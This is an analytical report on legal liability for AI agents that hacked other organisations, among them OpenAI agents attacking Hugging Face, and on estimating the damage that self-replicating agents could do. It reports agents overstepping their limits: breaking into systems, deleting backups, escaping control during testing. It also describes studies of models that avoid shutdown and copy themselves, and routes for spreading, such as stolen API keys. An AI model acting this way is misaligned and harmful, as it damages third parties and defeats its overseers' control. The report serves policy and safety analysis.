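Weil also considers what would happen if the law changed. A nightclub is liable when its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while throwing him out, but not when the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. By the same reasoning, a developer would be liable for an agent's misconduct in pursuit of an assigned task, but probably not for misconduct in pursuit of another goal the agent had acquired in training. Weil places the Hugging Face attack in the first category, because the agents were trying to get a top score on the test OpenAI had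 given them.

METR's findings mostly support his view, because the agents were trying to pass. But many joined group projects without considering whether these helped with their own tasks. If they did so out of a habit acquired in training, OpenAI could argue that they had stepped outside their assigned work, as the jealous bouncer did when he left the door.

It would be strange to accept this defence, because a developer would owe less the further its model's goals had drifted from what the developer wanted. Courts would also have to determine an agent's motive, which METR's investigators found hard to do. Strict liability avoids both problems because it applies regardless of motive, as it does to the owner of a tiger that injures someone.

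### Judging an agent by what a careful person would do

Another way to avoid the question of motive is to compare an agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intention could let the people who use them escape responsibility. They favour holding those people to objective standards, which depend on how someone behaved rather than what they were thinking. In their view, replacing a human worker with a program shouldn't reduce the care a company owes the public.

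Judging an AI agent by what a careful person would have done works well for Claude Opus 4.7's attack on the wrong company. A careful human tester would have stopped to ask whether the company had agreed to the test. A court could find this and hold the operator liable without deciding what the model believed.

The right comparison is less clear for hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on a message board, since no human team works like that. A reasonable person also wouldn't make some of the mistakes agents make, so a strict comparison could come close to strict liability in practice. Objective standards don't fill the gap in criminal law either, unless a legislature changes offences that require a person to have intended the access.

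### Bills that would change the answer

Weil reports that legislators have introduced bills in Rhode Island and New York based on the principle that someone should be liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor anyone who had adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent about it. The bills were still proposals when Weil wrote in July 2026, and he urged states and Congress to adopt the principle.

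In Congress, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for the people who run agents and the companies that develop them. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it didn't put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack.

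This would close much of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the access. But agents that program well can usually hack to some degree, so nearly every leading developer has reason to know this about its own agents. A trial would then mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. The bill would therefore apply something close to a negligence test to a crime for which, Murphy says, executives could go to prison.

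The rule for operators is also awkward as described, since a court can't easily find a program reckless. Hawley himself put it more clearly, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill had not become law by November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released a separate draft on 7 October to make it easier to sue developers.

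Companies are settling some of these questions by contract. Dickinson Wright says that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms matter most in cases like the deleted backups. The administrator's agent had permission to delete the folder, so the hacking statutes probably don't apply, and the company that lost its data may have signed away its claim against the provider. Hugging Face had not agreed to such terms with OpenAI when the agents broke in, so a clause like this wouldn't have stopped it from suing.

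### California sues OpenAI

Hugging Face chose not to sue, though its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California sued on 16 November.

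California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance law instead of the hacking statutes, which focus on who gained access to what. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by allowing agents into other organisations' systems. It also alleges that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims concern how OpenAI ran its business, so the court doesn't need to decide what the agents intended.

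Foreseeability will still matter. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the complaint, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

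CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying the suit appears to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This may be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it is risky to argue in court because, if every major developer had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could have foreseen it too.

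The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against both named OpenAI companies, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court might count violations in other ways. The state's other demands could matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that it wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct. No court had ruled on the claims when California filed them, and they may take years to resolve.

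### When nobody can find the operator

Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, then imagines an agent that controls its own cryptocurrency, copies itself to a rented server and no longer answers to anyone. Lopez says that nobody has yet documented such an agent, but that current technology would allow one.

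Somebody would still have started the agent. If investigators found that person, the law would treat them like the student with the weather records, and their guilt would depend largely on whether they had meant the agent to enter other people's machines. They could be hard to find, because investigators normally follow servers, accounts and payments, and when an agent runs on stolen computers, that trail leads to its victims. Hugging Face couldn't tell from its log which model had attacked it.

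If investigators can identify the model, its developer is easier to find than the operator. Under the principle behind the Rhode Island and New York bills, the developer might have to pay when nobody else was at fault. But nobody can show whether an unknown operator was at fault, so a court would have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Keith reports that panellists also saw difficulties with open models that several parties have modified. A developer that had to pay for damage done by every anonymous user's agent might stop publishing its weights, which would hurt defenders who rely on open-weight models, as Hugging Face did.

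Lopez describes the Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project launched in November 2026. It is meant to let people trace an agent to whoever launched it, much as the internet's domain system helps identify who runs a website. Registration would help with honest operators, but someone who planned to let an agent loose on strangers' computers would have little reason to register it.

A fund could also pay victims even if nobody finds the culprit. The panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents. Such a fund could compensate a hospital whose records an ownerless agent had destroyed, but it would do little to deter the person who released the agent. It might also run out of money, because insurance works best when accidents happen separately, and a replicating agent could damage thousands of computers in the same week.

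Courts can act against machines without knowing who controls them, as one did against the servers behind pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. A similar order could shut down a server that an ownerless agent was renting, if someone found the server before the agent copied itself elsewhere.

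## How far can the damage done by a replicating agent be predicted?

Defenders can work out the most damage a replicating agent could do on a network they know well, but nobody can yet forecast how much it would actually do. For a worm with a fixed payload, the total damage is roughly the number of machines it infects times the average loss per machine. Researchers learned to model the number of infections fairly well but never agreed on the average loss. That loss is much harder to estimate for an agent, because its copies may do different things on different machines.

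### How fast a worm spreads

The Code Red worm infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its spread with one equation:

dx/dt = K x (1 − x).

Here x is the share of vulnerable servers that the worm has infected, t is the time in hours, and K is the number of servers each copy can infect per hour at the start. New infections depend on how many copies are searching (x) and how many targets remain (1 − x). The worm therefore grows exponentially at first and slows down as it runs out of servers. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

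x = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T))),

where T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable servers.

Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to the number of probes per hour reaching one organisation's network and got a K of about 1.8. At that rate, the number of infected servers doubles about every 23 minutes at first, and the worm takes about five hours to get from 1% of the vulnerable servers to 99%. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC because of a limit in its own code, then started again on 1 August with a K of only about 0.7. The code hadn't changed, so they inferred that owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers in between.

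The equation leaves out firewalls and repairs made during the outbreak, and it assumes the worm picks its targets at random. Code Red II, released that August, more often tried addresses close to the infected machine's own, which made its spread much harder to model. The researchers also estimated K from the outbreak itself, so the good fit doesn't mean they could have predicted the worm's speed beforehand. Still, a single rate was enough to describe the growth of a worm whose copies all behaved alike.

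### What the damage costs

To calculate the financial damage from a worm, someone has to estimate the loss on each infected machine. Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson attempted this in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004). According to Bekker's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004), they imagined the worst worm they found plausible, attacking the United States through widely used Windows services. They wanted to know how seriously society should take the threat and how much it should spend on defence.

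An error in the estimated loss per machine makes the total wrong by the same proportion. For example, losses across 50 million machines would total $50 billion at $1,000 each, but $10 billion at $200 each.

Some network operators were sceptical at the time. In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a mailing-list thread from June 2004, one contributor noted that some people rebuild their Windows computers a few times a year anyway. If companies already budget for these rebuilds, a worm that forces one more may add little to their costs.

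The thread also lists estimates for real worms from a firm called mi2g, whose reputation the writer clearly doubted. They include $3 billion for SirCam and $37.1 billion for Sobig. Sobig was an email worm that didn't wipe disks, yet its supposed cost is about three quarters of Weaver and Paxson's worst case. The two figures may cover different countries, but more likely at least one is badly wrong.

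No worm since then appears to have matched the worst-case scenario, so nobody has been able to check the $50 billion estimate. But these disputes were mostly about how much the damage would cost. Analysts who had read a worm's wiping routine could at least agree that infected machines would lose their data. With an agent, they would have to predict what it would do as well as how much the damage would cost.

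### Averaging over what the copies might do

For an agent, the single loss per machine becomes an average over everything a copy might do:

E[L] = Σ P(a) × L(a).

P(a) is the probability that a copy takes course of action a, and L(a) is the loss this causes. Both depend on the machine and what is stored on it.

Suppose that copies of an agent behave as follows:

| What the copy does | Share of copies | Loss | Contribution to the average |
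|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful | 98% | $0 | $0 |
| Moderate damage | 1.9% | $10,000 | $190 |
| Severe damage | 0.1% | $5 million | $5,000 |

The average loss is $5,190 per copy, and about 96% of it comes from the rarest action.

A laboratory that ran this agent 300 times, independently, would have a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of never seeing the severe damage. In that case, it would probably see five or six moderate incidents and estimate an average loss of about $190, which is 1/27 of the true average. If it saw one severe incident, it would put the rate at 1 in 300 and the average loss at nearly $17,000, more than three times too high. The laboratory can't get close to the right answer from these runs alone, because the true rate amounts to 0.3 severe incidents per 300 runs and it can only observe a whole number.

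### What a clean test can rule out

When a test finds no harm, the laboratory can still calculate how high the true rate might be. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099.

The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation for n harmless runs is 3/n.

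A limit of 1% isn't very reassuring when the damage could be severe. If 1% of copies caused $5 million of damage each, the average loss would be at least $50,000 per copy, nearly ten times the true figure in the example. The laboratory would need about 3,000 harmless runs to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and about 3 million to bring it down to one in a million.

These limits also assume that the runs are independent and that the agent would behave the same way outside the laboratory. The runs in AISI's July tests were not independent. The second assumption is especially doubtful for a replicating agent, which would be running on other people's computers. Another thousand runs on the same test network would give a tighter limit for that network, but wouldn't establish what the agent would do on a hospital's network.

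### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Researchers have found several ways to estimate rates that ordinary tests would miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt might get a dangerous answer in 1 of 10,000 attempts and a safe one in the rest. They call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability. A developer can measure it even if a single answer to each prompt would look harmless.

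Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. If s(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, it should follow a nearly straight line for large n:

s(n) ≈ c + d log n.

Fitting c and d to the ten highest scores in a small test gives a line that can be extended to larger sets of prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts can then be used to forecast the worst prompt among 100,000.

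One study used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for behaviour that may never have appeared in the small test. But even those forecasts could be up to ten times too high or too low, which is a wide margin for estimating damage.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy its weights or important information elsewhere. They tried up to 90,000 sets of instructions, and their forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, which are much less open-ended than the situation of an agent with a shell. Jones and colleagues warn that the model might behave differently in more open-ended situations.

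Another approach is to make the rare behaviour common and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version and sample answers from it. They give each harmful answer the weight

P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the unsafe version).

An answer that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often counts as a hundredth of an answer. 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

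They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. Estimates from a set of requests still predicted the risk on new ones, so the method isn't limited to the exact wording tested. But a replicating agent would encounter file names, error messages and documents that weren't in any test, and any of them might change its behaviour as much as rewording a request does.

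In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one response in ten is unusually long, one in ten of those is longer still, and one in ten of those is extreme, the rate of extreme responses is one in a thousand. They generate their test prompts artificially and caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

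The best comparison of forecasts with real use is in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. It recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, and later made similar forecasts for related models. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate in real use, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

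Models also seem unable to tell these simulations from real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. This removes one of the main reasons to distrust a simulation that finds no problems.

However, the method depends on a record of similar use. OpenAI could forecast how a new model would behave in conversation because people had already had millions of conversations with earlier models. Nobody has a comparable record of agents copying themselves across strangers' computers. OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents by having another model simulate their tools. A laboratory could try the same with a replicating agent, but it would have to guess which computers to simulate.

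### When copies fail together

Knowing the correct average loss per copy isn't enough to predict the total damage from many copies. If the agent in the example makes 10,000 copies of itself, the expected total is $51.9 million. If the copies act independently, about ten of them cause severe damage, and the total usually falls between about $20 million and $85 million.

Suppose that all the copies do the same thing, with a 98% chance of no damage, a 1.9% chance of $100 million in damage and a 0.1% chance of $50 billion. The expected total is still $51.9 million. A compensation fund of $104 million, twice the expected total, would almost certainly be large enough if the copies acted independently. If they all did the same thing, the fund would probably never have to pay anything, but in the worst case it would cover about 0.2% of the damage.

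All copies of the first version of Code Red failed for the same reason. A bug made every copy start its random number generator from the same values, so copies on different machines kept attacking the same hundred lists of addresses, and the worm never spread far. A later version without the bug caused the July outbreak.

Copies of an agent usually have the same weights, instructions and harness. If one copy wrongly assumes that a certain kind of file is worthless, the others will often make the same mistake. They won't behave identically, because their outputs are partly random and each copy builds up its own history. But communication can make their behavior more alike again, as it did with the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

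Copies that work together may also spread in ways that a small test would miss. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model N agents that cooperate to take over computers and start more agents:

τ dN/dt = N [κ p(N) − μ].

In each period of length τ, the group makes one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. The group also loses a fraction μ of its agents in each period, for instance because defenders shut them down. On average, the group grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

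Suppose a group loses 10% of its agents each day and a success adds one new agent for every two existing ones. To grow on average, the group must succeed more than 20% of the time. A small group that succeeds 5% of the time will shrink by an average of 7.5% a day. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a larger group can search through more ways of breaking in, and each tenfold increase in useful work removes the same share of the remaining failures. If that share is 37%, a group that can do ten times as much work as the small one succeeds 40% of the time and grows by an average of 10% a day, even though no individual agent is more capable.

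Code Red could spread from a single machine and slowed down as it ran out of targets. In this model, by contrast, agents could die out in every small test and still multiply rapidly once there were enough of them. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and repeating the tests for each new AI model.

They describe their theory as a toy and don't offer it as a precise forecast. The theory assumes that the agents never run short of computers and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions favour growth, and the second seems especially generous. The theory is still a good reason not to extrapolate from ten agents to 10,000, but it only predicts how many agents there will be, not what they will do.

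### What threat models assume

A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, and how. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises an influential one, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), as describing autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Those two activities would help with almost any long-running goal, whether mining cryptocurrency or collecting weather records, so knowing that an agent does both isn't enough to predict what else it would do with the computers it took over.

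Later accounts also focus on how agents would spread. Crawley and Tanaka list ways agents could start more agents, such as stealing the keys customers use to access a model, running an open-weight model on hacked computers, or copying their own weights to outside servers. They compare this to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) names uncontrolled spread, excessive use of computing resources and disruption of critical services as possible harms.

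Some of the harm an agent causes as a by-product of copying itself is fairly easy to price. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour and 10,000 copies each occupy one, the owners lose computing time worth $480,000 a day. The harm from a disrupted service is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the GPU was being used to generate cartoons or analyze hospital scans.

Air and colleagues distinguish self-replicating agents that people release deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. When a criminal releases the agent, analysts may be able to infer the likely damage from the criminal's aims, as they could with the extortionist who used Claude Code. If an agent starts copying itself unprompted, they can base a prediction only on its original task and whatever reasoning it wrote down.

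### What replication tests leave unmeasured

Early tests required agents to do only part of the work of replicating. Air and colleagues describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) in which a Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but had direct access to the target computer from the start. RepliBench, by Black and colleagues (2025), tested the necessary skills separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but it had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. An agent that succeeded in 7% of attempts could score about 50% under this rule.

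Air and colleagues combined the steps. Their agents had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to obtain a login, copy a model and harness to the target computer, and get the copy to respond. The results leave out runs in which the model refused:

| Model doing the work | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 runs | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 runs | 33% |
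| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 runs | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 runs | 81% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their results therefore measure how well they can hack systems and install a model, not whether they could have copied themselves.

Excluding refusals is reasonable when measuring capability, but it makes the figures less useful for predicting what would happen in practice. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. But a determined criminal could reword the request or switch to a model that refuses less often.

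In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The chain started from one prompt and ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued. But they had configured each computer to point to the next target, and every target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences.

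In tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 9% on the second target and 6% on the third. An agent that can keep trying may still succeed at these rates. At 6% per attempt, it has a roughly even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts if nobody notices the failed ones.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" and conflicting. It bases this on the studies by Pan and Black, so it doesn't consider Air and colleagues' experiment or the Toronto worm. Both make its conclusion look too cautious about whether agents can hack and copy themselves. But the review points out that neither study showed an agent replicating for long without help while it obtained resources, avoided detection and expanded its computing power. The 2026 experiments haven't shown this either, since neither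 had active defenders.

There is less evidence on whether agents would replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service that the agent has to maintain. Such tests can show when an agent starts making copies, but they don't measure what the copies do afterwards. They therefore provide no figures for the probabilities and losses in the expected-loss formula.

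AI companies have also given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer includes replication among the capabilities that trigger one of its higher levels of protection, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### Does a narrow goal limit the harm?

An agent's goal arguably makes its behaviour more predictable. An agent that copies itself to collect old weather records needs storage, internet access and computers to run on. It has no reason to wipe disks, since that would disable computers it could use and alert their owners. It also has no grudge like the one Blaster's author evidently had against Microsoft.

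Some of the evidence fits this view. In the cases investigated so far, agents have rarely caused gratuitous destruction, even when they had the access to do so, as at Hugging Face.

But the same goal can make other kinds of harm useful. If an administrator keeps removing the weather agent, it can collect more records by disabling the administrator's security software. It can also delete the backups if the disk is full, or steal a login if an archive requires one. Such steps can be hard to foresee, as Mythos 5's search for a phone number was.

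A program can also cause harm that doesn't serve its goal. The Morris worm crashed computers by accident, and a weather agent that copied itself too often could likewise overload a hospital's servers without gaining any extra records.

How much a narrow goal limits the damage therefore depends heavily on what gets in the agent's way. The weather agent might do little harm on a network with plenty of free storage and open archives, but it would have many more reasons to cause damage on a crowded network with vigilant administrators. Forecasters can reasonably guess that it will seek computing power and credentials and try to keep running, but they are much less able to predict which methods it will use or what else those methods will break.

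Whether the goal has an end point also matters. An agent told to collect 10,000 records has a reason to stop making copies once it has them, whereas one told to collect as many as possible does not. A clear end point helps only if each copy keeps the original instructions. The prompt passed unchanged from copy to copy in Air and colleagues' demonstration, but the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote parts of its own files.

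### Setting an upper limit instead

Defenders can avoid predicting exact actions by asking how much an agent could possibly destroy. For a closed network, the limit is

D_max = Σ Vᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the largest loss anyone could cause on machine i, and the sum covers every machine the agent can reach.

Suppose an agent at a clinic can reach 40 computers. Thirty-nine would cost $5,000 each to rebuild, and the last holds patient records whose loss would cost $2 million. The agent can do at most $2,195,000 of damage. If the clinic keeps a copy of the records offline and could restore that computer for $20,000, the maximum falls to $215,000. The clinic can calculate this maximum without knowing the agent's goal or the probability of any action.

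This calculation covers destroyed data but not stolen data. An offline copy doesn't help if the agent publishes the patients' records, so the clinic would have to add the cost of a leak. If the agent can also reach the internet, the clinic has to include losses on other people's computers. The limit then becomes too high to be useful, which is a good reason to restrict the agent's internet access.

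Code Red provides some evidence that limiting access works. When the worm returned in August 2001, it spread at about 40% of its earlier rate because many owners had patched their servers. The same patches would have slowed any worm that used the same flaw, whatever its payload.

Computing power sets another limit. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few office computers have, so a worm that carried this model would run out of suitable machines much sooner than Blaster did. But the copies could run only the harness on ordinary computers and use stolen API keys to send requests to a model elsewhere. The company running that model could then cut them off if it noticed the misuse.

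A limit based on what agents can currently do is the least durable. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs on Air and colleagues' test, and Opus 4.6, released the following February, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs in which it didn't refuse, which puts its success rate below about 3.5% at 95% confidence. That limit may well be right for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded a third of the time.

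A hospital deciding which machines an agent may reach can use an upper limit on damage straight away, because it needs to know how much it could lose and how much of that loss closing a connection would prevent. An insurer could use the same limit to cap a policy, but to set a fair premium it would also need the probability of each loss, which nobody has for a replicating agent.
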